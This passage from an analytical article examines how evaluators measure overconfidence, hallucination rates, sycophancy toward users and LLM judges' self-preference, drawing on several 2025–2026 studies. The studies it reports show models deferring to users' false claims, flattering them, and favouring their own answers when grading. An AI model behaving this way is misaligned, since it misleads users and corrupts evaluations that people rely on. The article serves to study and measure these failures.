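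Mazzaccara and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, with its reasoning mode turned off. When the story left the answer open, the model still expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in ordinary words (for example, by using "is" instead of "might be"), 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

The first two figures show real errors, because the story contained all the available evidence. The third is harder to interpret. The instruction was to rate confidence "about the answer to the yes/no question", so a 5 might express certainty that the answer is unknown. That reading is speculative, but an evaluator who used only the rating scale would have found nearly six times as much overconfidence as one who looked at the model's wording.

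The researchers also increased the activity of twenty internal features that they had linked to uncertainty. This corrected 32 of 34 errors in the model's wording and 30 of 82 errors where it could have said "I don't know", but only 1 of 241 errors on the rating scale. So at least some of the wording errors occurred because the model's uncertainty signal was too weak to change the answer.

#### The same model before and after training

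An evaluator can sometimes use an earlier version of a model as a baseline. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models with their base versions, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. They measured calibration error, the average distance between confidence and accuracy, using the probabilities the models gave to the four options in multiple-choice questions. The error averaged about 6 points for the base versions and 22 for the finished models in their usual chat format.

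Tricky questions and hidden difficulty can't easily explain this increase, since both versions answered the same questions. The finished models were also slightly more accurate, so they hadn't lost the relevant knowledge. Calibration error includes underconfidence as well as overconfidence, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' other results suggest that most of the error was overconfidence. The comparison assumes only that the later training gave the models no good reason to become so much surer, so nobody has to work out how much confidence each answer deserved.

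#### Four rival answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, too, was more confident in answers placed in its own turn. The increase was 8 to 22 points, depending on how they measured confidence.

They also added up each model's confidence in the four options for a question. Only one option can be right, so it seems the total should be 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure, when the answers were in the model's turn, and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's turn.

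Without an answer key, these totals don't prove that the model is overconfident, because each option appeared in a separate conversation where the model saw different evidence. Suppose a friend who is right 70% of the time tells you the answer to a question you know nothing about. You should be 70% confident in that answer. If we reran the conversation four times and your friend gave a different answer each time, your confidence would add up to 280%, even though you made no mistake in any of the conversations.

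The finished models chose the right option 73% of the time on average. An agent that couldn't judge the options, and relied only on the fact that it had apparently chosen the one in front of it, would therefore reach a total of about 290%. The models could judge the options, so their evidence probably warranted a total well below that. The highest observed total, 315%, is too high even for an agent that couldn't judge them. For the lower totals, the experiment doesn't show how much of the excess was a mistake.

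An evaluator could settle the matter by showing the model all four options in one conversation and asking for the probability of each. The evidence would then be the same for all four, so any total above 100% would be an error.

### What a "hallucination rate" measures

Many evaluations record whether a model answered or said it didn't know, and evaluators draw conclusions about its confidence from that instead of asking the model how confident it is. A prominent example is AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis that covers business, law, health, science and other subjects.

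Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version from October 2026, reports a "hallucination rate" for each model:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right. Among the models tested in fall 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%.

Even careful readers can misunderstand the figure. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news article, describes it as wrong answers divided by all answers, but also reports that Gemini 3 Pro had 54% accuracy and a rate of 88%. Those can't both be shares of the same total. The model answered about 40% of the questions wrong, which is 88% of the 46% it didn't get right.

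Others treat the rate as a measure of confidence. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that a high value "indicates overconfidence, not ignorance". *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the test, attributes "effective calibration" to some models that have both high accuracy and low rates.

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It is 70% confident in each of its answers to 80 of them, and its evidence warrants exactly that confidence. It answers those 80 and declines the other 20. On average, it gets 56 right and 24 wrong, so its hallucination rate is 24 ÷ (24 + 20), or about 55%, even though it isn't overconfident about any of the questions.

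The rate can mislead in both directions. The first model in the table is the one just described, and the other two are also invented.

| Confidence in the answers it gives | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56 | 24 | 20 | 55% |
| 99% | 99 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 95% | 5 | 5 | 90 | 5% |

The second model is calibrated and almost always right, but it has the worst possible rate because it never declines to answer. The third has an excellent rate because it seldom answers, even though it is badly overconfident when it does.

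Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4% means that it nearly always declined, or gave a partial answer, when it would otherwise have been wrong. This is evidence against Sun and colleagues' suggestion that models have no way to tell what they don't know, at least for current models. But the figure doesn't show whether Gemini 4 Argon also declined many questions that it could have answered correctly.

#### When is a guess worth making?

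Whether a model should answer at 70% confidence depends on how much a wrong answer counts against it. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining a question counts as zero, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. The model with a 55% hallucination rate scores 56 − 24, or 32 points. If it declined every question, its hallucination rate and its net score would both be zero.

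The net score is the basis for a better test of overconfidence. If a model answers only when it is at least 50% confident, and its confidence is justified, at least half of its answers should be right. This is the hit-rate test with *q* set at 50%. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 had 39% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of the questions. Excluding partial answers, 44% of its answers were right. Grok 4 had the same accuracy but a hallucination rate of 64%, so about half of its answers were right. GPT-5 fails the test and Grok 4 just about passes, although neither *AA-Omniscience* nor Artificial Analysis' website applies it.

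GPT-5's failure shows overconfidence only if it was aiming for a good net score. There is good reason to doubt this because, as Artificial Analysis (2025) noted when it launched the test, most evaluations don't penalize wrong answers, which encourages developers to build models that attempt every question. Such a model might answer at 30% confidence because wrong answers usually carry no penalty. It would be guessing too freely for this test, and a user who took its guesses for knowledge could be harmed, but it wouldn't necessarily be confident that its answers were right.

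An evaluator could distinguish overconfidence from a poor guessing policy by asking for a probability with each answer. If the model assigns a probability of 30% to answers that are right 30% of the time, its confidence is calibrated and its policy on guessing needs to change. If it assigns 90% to the same answers, it is overconfident, unless the questions were tricky or harder than the available information indicated.

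## When agreeing with a user is warranted

Evaluators usually measure sycophancy by counting how often a model drops its answer after a user disagrees. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a typical result from Fanous and colleagues, who classed models' behavior on medical and mathematical questions as sycophantic in 58.2% of cases. But the models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases.

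To call a model sycophantic, an evaluator has to know how far it moved toward the user's view and how far it should have moved. An evaluator can't learn either from a count of changed answers. The count includes a model whose credence in its answer falls from 51% to 49% but misses one whose credence falls from 95% to 55%.

### How reliable must the user be?

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. A model is rightly 70% sure of A, and the user says B. If users like this one are right 75% of the time, Bayes' rule gives:

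P(B given that the user says B) = (0.3 × 0.75) ÷ (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25) = 0.5625

B is now 56% likely, so the model should switch. If such users are right only 60% of the time, B is 39% likely. The model should then keep its answer, but its confidence in A should fall from 70% to 61%.

With users who are right 75% of the time, 1,000 questions of this kind would on average go like this:

| | User says A | User says B | Total |
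|---|---|---|---|
| A is right | 525 | 175 | 700 |
| B is right | 75 | 225 | 300 |

A model that switches whenever the user says B corrects 225 mistakes and abandons 175 correct answers, so its score rises from 700 to 750. Someone who looked only at the 175 abandoned answers would see a model deferring to mistaken users.

When the user and the model disagree, adopting the user's answer breaks even if the user is right as often as the model, here 70% of the time. This holds even if the two tend to make the same mistakes. If the user gets 750 of 1,000 questions right and the model gets 700, the difference of 50 must come from the questions where they disagree, because they score the same wherever they agree. The relevant figure is how reliable users are on questions like these. If they speak up only when they feel sure, it is how often their objections are right.

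With more than two options, a model can be justified in switching to a user's answer even if users are usually wrong. Suppose there are ten options, the model gives 70% to A, 20% to B and the remaining 10% to the other eight, and the user chooses B. If users' mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, a mistaken user will rarely choose B. The model should then prefer B if users are right more than 28% of the time. If B is a popular misconception that attracts half of all mistakes, that threshold rises to about 64%.

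A bare "Are you sure?" can also be evidence that an answer is wrong. Suppose users ask it after 40% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Of 1,000 answers given with 70% confidence, they would question 120 wrong ones and 140 right ones, so the model's confidence in a questioned answer should fall to 54%. The model should express less confidence, but on a two-option question it should keep its answer.

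### Tests in which the user is always wrong

Many evaluators select on the outcome by keeping only the questions that a model first answered correctly, then having a simulated user insist on a wrong answer. In the two-option example, the evaluator would keep the 700 questions where A is right and have the user say B each time. A model that rightly expected users to be correct 75% of the time would switch on all 700 and get a sycophancy rate of 100%. A model that ignored users would get a rate of 0%, although with real users it would miss 225 corrections.

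Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that evaluators should judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turned out to be correct.

One partial remedy is to test changes from right answers to wrong ones as well as from wrong to right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on questions from four sets. If a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. If it answered incorrectly, the next message contained a reference note supporting the right answer.

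| Model | Accuracy before feedback | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.8% | 70.5% | 60.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.6% | 73.6% | 64.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 48.0% | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.9% | 17.1% | 53.7% |

Ma and colleagues call the first kind of change "unsupported" because the user named an answer but gave no new information. These models were wrong about half the time, though, so even a moderately reliable user would often have been worth following. Comparing the models is more informative, because Qwen3-8B was hardly more accurate than Llama-3.1-8B but gave way to the user about a quarter as often. Both rates could be warranted only if Qwen3-8B was much better at recognizing which of its answers were right, and we can't tell from the accuracy figures whether it was.

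### Comparing the user with a stranger

Atwell and colleagues designed BASIL to deal with this problem. They used three tasks without certain answers: predicting how a conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether it would be acceptable in a given country. Each question came with a piece of evidence, and the model estimated the probability of an outcome under three conditions.

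- In the abstract condition, the prompt gave the evidence and nobody's opinion.
- In the third-party condition, it added that a person with a common first name believed the outcome would occur.
- In the user condition, it replaced that person's name with "I".

The third-party condition is the important addition. If a stranger's opinion is evidence, a model's answers should shift somewhat between the first two conditions. A further shift in the user condition is harder to justify, since the prompt gives no reason to think the user knows more than the stranger.

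Atwell and colleagues also asked for the model's prior and for how likely the evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. Putting these into Bayes' rule gives the estimate consistent with the model's other answers. Suppose a model puts an outcome at 40% before seeing the evidence, and gives the evidence a 60% chance of appearing if the outcome will occur and a 30% chance if it won't. The consistent estimate is then 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.18), or 57%.

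BASIL has two metrics. The descriptive one is the change in the model's log-odds, which is ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. The normative one is the change in the model's distance from the consistent estimate. If the model in the example gives 65% in the abstract condition and 75% in the user condition, that distance grows from 8 to 18 percentage points.

The table below gives the descriptive results for the six untuned models when asked once for a percentage. The last column shows how much the extra effect of the user would change an estimate of 50%.

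| Model | Effect of a stranger's opinion (log-odds) | Extra effect when it was the user's | An estimate of 50% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 52% |

Attributing the opinion to the user rather than a stranger had a statistically significant extra effect for every model, but the effect was tiny in the last two. For GPT-4o mini, comparing only the abstract and user conditions would have shown a shift of 0.40, but most of that shift also appeared when the opinion was a stranger's.

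The normative results are harder to interpret. A user's opinion increased the error when a model's estimate was already too high and usually reduced it when the estimate was too low. This is mostly arithmetic, because Atwell and colleagues looked at cases in which the opinion had raised the estimate. Across all cases, the change in error ranged from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 6. These changes are small compared with the existing error, since the models' estimates were about 30 points from the consistent estimates even without a user's opinion.

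The consistent estimate also takes no account of the user's opinion. Any movement toward the user counts as a departure from it, unless the model was too low to begin with, even though the third-party condition exists because opinions can be evidence. To correct this, an evaluator could also ask the model how likely such a user would be to hold the opinion if it were true and if it were false. (This suggestion is an inference from the formula.)

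A model can also stop favoring users without becoming more independent. When Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent estimates, the extra effect of the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the effect of a stranger's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66.

### The same false claim from different sources

BASIL's models were mostly small, and its stranger had no credentials. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested four frontier models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard academic questions, most with ten options. They kept questions that a model answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. To make the option plausible, they chose the wrong answer that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, rated most likely.

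They then varied who made the claim: the user ("I believe the answer is..."), someone the user had asked, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources, or a lookup tool the model called. Models followed the credible sources far more often than the user. Tool results were particularly influential, and most models shifted nearly as much when the user merely reported what the tool had returned.

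The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher accuracy (20%, 50% or 90%). This is reasonable, and switching to the source's answer could be warranted even though that answer was false. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives 90% to its own answer and 5% to the one the source endorses. If the source is right 90% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong options, the endorsed option becomes about 81% likely.

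In another test, the user and a more credible source each endorsed a different wrong answer. When models abandoned their own answers, they more often sided with the credible source, in many cases by a large margin. A model that put pleasing the user above all else would have sided with the user.

#### Opus 5 and Sonnet 5

To test whether models that resist users also resist good evidence, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad added questions that the models had first answered incorrectly and had the user or source endorse the right answer. These made up half of the questions, so the rates below combine warranted corrections with harmful ones.

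| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted a credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 would look much better than Sonnet 5 on a test of sycophancy alone. But it also kept its own answer in nearly three-quarters of the cases where an expert, textbook or tool contradicted it. Sonnet 5 deferred to users far more often, but it distinguished more sharply between users and credible sources.

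We can't tell from the rates which model weighed the evidence better. Half of the suggestions were right and half were wrong, so a model that always followed them and one that never did would both get half of their answers right. Opus 5 may also have been surer of its first answers, which would have given it more reason to keep them.

The researchers added system prompts that warned against being too agreeable and mentioned only the user. The models then followed users less, but they also followed credible sources less, and the two declines were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Differences in confidence can't explain this result, because each comparison was between different instructions to a single model.

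#### Removing a thousand weights

The two behaviors also seem to share some internal mechanisms. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad studied two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, because their method requires access to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. They collected 512 responses from each model in which it had given in to a user. For each weight, they estimated how much less likely those responses would become if the weight were zero. They excluded weights that mattered for ordinary question answering and instruction following, then set to zero the 1,000 weights with the largest estimated effects among the rest.

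On new questions with the same wording, Llama-3.1-8B gave way to users in 37.5% of cases, down from 57.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B in 29.4%, down from 51.3%. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size made almost no difference. The models' performance on unrelated tasks changed little.

But the models also became less responsive to correct information. Before the change, a reliable source's correct assertion raised Llama-3.1-8B's log-odds for the right answer by 6.14 on average, enough to raise an answer's probability from 1% to 82%. Afterward, it raised them by 2.86, enough to go from 1% to only 15%. The researchers had chosen the weights without using any examples with outside sources.

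They then repeated the selection using only examples in which the model had followed a reliable source. The overlap with the original selection was substantial but far from complete, at 39% of the chosen weights for Llama-3.1-8B and 30% for Qwen2.5-7B. By comparison, two selections based on different samples of sycophantic examples shared 85% and 70% in the two models, respectively, while one based on plain factual recall shared about 1%.

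Training can have the same side effect. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep correct answers under pressure, the rate at which it gave in fell by 32.9 points on a fact-checking set, but the rate at which it corrected mistakes after seeing evidence also fell, by about 50 points. Training for both goals at once helped but did not always solve the problem.

A model could use the same weights to respond to a textbook and to an unsupported opinion and still give the opinion too much influence, so shared weights don't make sycophancy rational.

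### What remains as bias

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. BASIL's user effect is in the same direction. This difference is the best candidate for a bias toward the user, because the claim is the same and neither person has credentials.

One of the third-party prompts was "I asked someone else, and they said the answer was" followed by the option. A user who passes on someone else's answer without endorsing it may doubt it, so a model could be justified in giving that answer less weight than the user's own. BASIL's prompts are less open to this objection because they differ only in whether they use a name or "I".

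Models don't favor the user in every comparison. When Ma and colleagues presented the reference note as the user's own claim, all four models corrected fewer of their mistakes on average. Qwen3-8B's correction rate fell from 53.7% to 40.0%. That makes sense if a reference is more reliable than a user's claim.

Another approach is to choose questions on which the user's opinion should count for almost nothing. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) used 349 claims on which a typical user is unlikely to know anything that a model doesn't. One example is the claim that social media makes teenagers more anxious. They wrote prompts that leaned toward or away from each claim and removed any that contained new evidence. Other models then estimated how much confidence in the claim each prompt and response expressed.

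The score is the slope of the log-odds expressed in the response on the log-odds expressed in the prompt, multiplied by 100. With a score of 28, if a user goes from sounding undecided to sounding 90% sure, the model goes from 50% to about 65%. Among the flagship models in August 2026, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai scored 28 and Claude Fable 5 scored about zero. When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, every model deferred more, and Fable 5's score rose to 19. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks in which the truth clearly mattered to the user, because accepting a premise is often part of doing the task.

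A model that agreed with users only when warranted would score close to zero on such questions, so GLM-5.2's score of 28 is good evidence of sycophancy. The exact scores are less certain because they depend on which of two models wrote the prompts. Every tested model scored 8 to 22 points higher in conversation on one writer's prompts than on the other's, though the ranking of the models was nearly the same for both.

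Information about the user can also change the answer. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gave 14 models messages containing claims that were false, disputed or impossible to verify. Adding a paragraph about the user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The rate rose for every model, and the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A paragraph about somebody else had little effect. Some profiles might have made a claim more credible, for instance by mentioning relevant work, but it is hard to see how that could justify agreeing with claims that should have been challenged.

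The same models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it. A user's unwillingness to listen is not evidence for their claim. But this comparison is weaker than the one with profiles because the messages also differed in other ways.

### Did training for approval cause it?

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that developers train models to win human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of responses, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer to hear that they are right, the language model will learn to agree with them.

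*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) compared 23 features of responses in human preference data collected by Anthropic. A match with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response people preferred. People also tended to prefer truthful responses.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such preferences would make a model more sycophantic. In an idealized version of the training, the probability of each response changes according to:

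new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly the training pushes toward high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time. If β is 1 and responses that agree all score one point higher than responses that correct the user, the rate rises to about 40%. If they score one point lower, it falls to about 8%. A model that never agreed with the false belief would not change, because the training can only reweight responses the model might already give.

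Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested how often reward models score agreement above correction, using questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring response from more candidates made agreement more common on these questions and less common on the rest. A model trained with human feedback was also more sycophantic than its predecessor.

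This is the best evidence for the approval account, because it connects the reward to a change in behavior. It also shows that the reward models favored correcting the user on most questions.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for agreement in the human data. They measured it as how often people preferred the more agreeable response minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on pairs of responses, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. People often preferred agreement where it was appropriate, for example with valid factual claims. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment.

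They also trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from an AI judge whose grading instructions emphasized either values such as supportiveness or their opposites. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when trained with the first kind of instructions and in 36.9% with the second. The researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to encourage sycophancy, so the experiment shows that reward can increase inappropriate agreement, but not how much it does so in commercial models.

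#### Do the two accounts conflict?

The approval account and the updating account mostly don't conflict, because the first explains how a model acquired the habit of agreeing with users and the second describes what that habit consists of. Training could make a model more deferential by increasing the weight it gives to users' statements. Itai Shapira is the first author of both papers, and the later one presents its account as a refinement of the approval account.

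Whether the resulting deference is rational depends on why people rewarded agreement, and the preference data contain signs of two reasons. If people rewarded agreement because the users in the training data were usually right, the model learned something true about those users, but it may also be deferring to less reliable ones. If they rewarded agreement because it was pleasant, the model learned to trust users more than the evidence supported.

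The accounts do make different predictions if seeking approval means adjusting answers to suit whoever will see them. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told models either that the user would see the answer and could reply, or that only a private grader would see it. A user's false claim shifted the models' answers by similar amounts in both conditions. To check that the models could distinguish the two conditions and act on the difference, the researchers gave them a separate choice whose payoff depended on who received the response.

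That is evidence against a deliberate attempt to please the user, but weaker evidence against a trained habit, which could persist when there is no user to please. The prompt in both conditions also said that only factual correctness would affect the score, and the factual answer was a single letter, so the models had little reason or opportunity to be tactful.

A result from the same paper's tests of the two small models fits the approval account better. Some prompts expressed a wish instead of a belief, such as "I really want the answer to be" followed by a wrong option. Llama-3.1-8B gave way to wishes in 57.7% of cases, about as often as to beliefs and doubts (57.4%). Qwen2.5-7B gave way to wishes more often than to beliefs and doubts (73.6% against 51.3%). A user's wish is not evidence about a question of science or common sense. The models may have treated some wishes as instructions,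 since one version was "I'd be pleased if you said" the option, but they would still have been accommodating the user rather than drawing on the user's knowledge.

An instruction to consider whether the user's claims were correct reduced Llama-3.1-8B's rate of deference to wishes to 4.3%, while its rate for beliefs and doubts fell only to 21.8%. The same instruction lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate for wishes to 41.8% and hardly changed its rate for beliefs and doubts. So this instruction can reduce deference to wishes more than deference to opinions, at least in these models.

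The updating account also explains little about flattery. Removing the 1,000 weights did not consistently reduce excessive praise for users' work or excessive support for their side in personal conflicts. A user who shares a poem hoping for praise gives the model very little evidence about the poem's quality, so a learned preference for approval remains the more natural explanation for undeserved praise.

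## When a judge model's preference for its own answers is bias

Developers often have one model grade the answers of others, because human graders are slow and expensive. The grades can determine a model's place on a leaderboard, and some developers use them in training. Self-preference, in which a judge favors its own answers more than their quality warrants, would distort both the rankings and the training. But a judge can choose its own answers very often without self-preference, because those answers may be better.

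Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs of answers, each pairing one of its own with a rival's. Its answers are better in 500 pairs, but it votes for itself in 800. By the share test, this is rationalizable if the judge is no more than 62.5% sure in those votes (0.5 ÷ 0.8). For example, it might find no mistake in its own answer in 800 pairs, of which its answer is better in 480, and find a mistake in the other 200, of which its answer is better in only 20. It should then be 60% sure that its answer is better in each of the 800 pairs, and vote for itself in all of them.

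If the judge were 90% sure of each of its 800 votes, about 720 of them would have to be right for that confidence to be accurate, but its answers are better in only 500 pairs. An evaluator therefore needs the judge's confidence as well as its votes. Many studies take this confidence from the token probabilities that the judge gives to "A" and "B". They usually ask the judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders, because judges often favor the answer in a particular position.

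### Raw win rates and outside judges

According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that leading models recognized and favored their own outputs, and that better recognition was correlated with stronger favoritism. Early studies often used raw win rates, which measure only how often a judge chooses its own answers. One example is Claude Opus 5's 99.4% win rate in its own rankings.

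A judge model's raw win rate for its own answers can suggest self-preference even when the model underrates them. In *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time, while Llama chose Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time. A panel of three outside models chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, which suggests that Qwen slightly underrated them.

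Chen and colleagues call such a panel a "gold" judge. They subtract the win rate the panel gives the judge model's answers from the win rate the judge model gives them itself. If the panel is right, the difference can't be due to the judge model writing better answers. On 100 pairs, the panel agreed with human raters 74% of the time.

Another approach is to compare the judge's verdicts with votes from the public. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) did this for GPT-4, using pairs of answers that included one from GPT-4.

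| | GPT-4 chose itself | GPT-4 chose the rival |
|---|---|---|
| People preferred GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 |
| People preferred the rival's answer | 160 | 118 |

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. Wataoka and colleagues used the difference, 0.52, as their measure of bias.

An unbiased judge can score even higher. People preferred GPT-4's answers in 88% of these pairs. A judge that knew this, and could see nothing else to separate the two answers, should vote for GPT-4 every time and would get the maximum score of 1. By the subtraction method, GPT-4's bias was only about 2 points, since it chose itself in 90% of the pairs. (Both points are inferences from the published counts.)

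Subtraction also has a weakness, because it penalizes poor judges. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, had a bias score of 41.7 points in Chen and colleagues' study. A judge that flipped a coin would give itself half the votes, so if its answers deserved to win only 8% of the time, it would score about the same.

### Support for answers that lost

In 2025, another team, led by Wei-Lin Chen, measured how often judges favored their own wrong answers to math, coding and multiple-choice questions. The answer key settles which answer was better, but keeping only the pairs that the judge lost selects on the outcome. For example, a judge that is rightly 60% sure of its own answer in every pair will still be 60% sure of it in the 40% of pairs it loses, even if it has no self-preference.

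Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split a judge's total bias into two parts that make this visible:

bias = (share of pairs lost × support for itself in them) − (share of pairs won × support for the rival in them)

The first part is called unearned credit and the second unrecognized merit. For the judge in the example, the parts are 0.4 × 0.6 and 0.6 × 0.4. Both equal 0.24, so they cancel and the total bias is zero. The same is true of any judge whose credences are calibrated, so unearned credit alone can't show that a judge is biased.

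Roytburg and colleagues still focus on unearned credit, because it is where harmful self-preference would appear, but they compare it with a matched control:

1. Take a question on which the judge's answer lost to a reference model's answer, according to an answer key or outside judges.
2. Find another model whose answer to the same question also lost to that reference answer. This is the proxy answer.
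3. Have the judge compare each losing answer with the reference answer, and record the probability it gives to the losing one.
4. Subtract the probability for the proxy answer from the probability for the judge's own. If there are several proxy answers, use their average.

The judge in the example should also give a matched proxy answer 60%, so the difference is zero. A paired t-test then checks whether the average difference over all questions is larger than chance would produce. Both comparisons use the same question and reference answer, so a question that is too hard for the judge should raise its support for both losing answers. The control therefore rules out the explanation that the judge was unsure rather than biased.

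### What the control changed

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this control, using 16 models and nine sets of tasks. The table shows some of the results. The third column is calculated from the other two figures.

| Judge and task | Support for its own losing answers | Support for proxy answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading comprehension (QuALITY) | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 |
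| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general instructions (AlpacaEval) | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, general instructions (AlpacaEval) | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, general instructions (AlpacaEval) | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

By the older measure, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers on reading comprehension 30% undeserved support, but it gave other models' wrong answers even more. Gemma-2-9B, by contrast, gave its own losing answers more than twice as much support as other models' losing answers.

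In 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and task, the judge supported its own losing answers significantly more than the proxy answers. The difference was positive but not significant in five, and zero or negative in 21. If no judge favored itself, about three of the 54 tests should have been significant by chance, so self-preference, or something that looks like it, remains in many cases after the control.

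Roytburg and colleagues also report that uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference. In their abstract, they apply this figure to the results that stayed significant, but the individual results show that it is an average over the 50 combinations that didn't involve news summaries. For each combination, they divided the judge's support for the proxy answers, which were another model's losing answers, by its support for its own losing answers. Judges' support for their own losing answers was higher by an average of just under 5 percentage points in those 50 combinations.

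The control also reverses a conclusion about model size. Chen and colleagues found that larger models favored themselves less, with a bias score of only 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B. When Roytburg and colleagues reanalyzed the same answers, the difference was about zero for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 9.2 points for the 14B model and 11.9 for the 32B model. The 0.5B model was close to guessing, whoever had written the answer. The 32B model was much better at rejecting losing answers, but worse at rejecting its own than those of other models.

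### Are equally wrong answers equally persuasive?

Two answers can lose to the same reference answer by very different margins. An impartial judge might give the closer answer a 45% probability of being better than the reference and the weaker answer 25%. If the judge had written the closer answer, this 20-point gap would look like self-preference.

The results for news summaries suggest that such mismatches matter. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave proxy summaries 18 to 23 points more support than their own. They may have been biased against their own summaries, but GPT-4's proxy summaries came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3, and may have been better.

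A mismatch between judges and their proxies could also produce the trend with model size. When a strong model loses, it may lose narrowly, while the proxy answers often come from weaker models. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges and their proxies had similar win rates overall (a correlation of 0.85), but this doesn't guarantee that their individual answers match.

They tried two stricter ways to match answers on the math, coding and multiple-choice tasks. One kept only proxy answers with the same wrong final answer as the judge's, and the other kept only answers from the two models closest to the judge in accuracy. Three of the eleven judges clearly favored themselves when the wrong answer was the same. The table gives their average differences in percentage points, with standard errors.

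| Judge | All proxy answers | Same wrong answer | Two closest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 ± 1.7 | 7.9 ± 2.5 | 7.9 ± 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 ± 1.7 | 11.8 ± 2.4 | 3.9 ± 3.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 ± 1.8 | 13.5 ± 2.3 | 2.1 ± 3.2 |

The middle column matters most because it addresses another explanation besides bias. A judge that wrongly treats C as the correct answer will favor any response that concludes C, whoever wrote it. But these three judges favored their own responses even over others that reached the same wrong conclusion.

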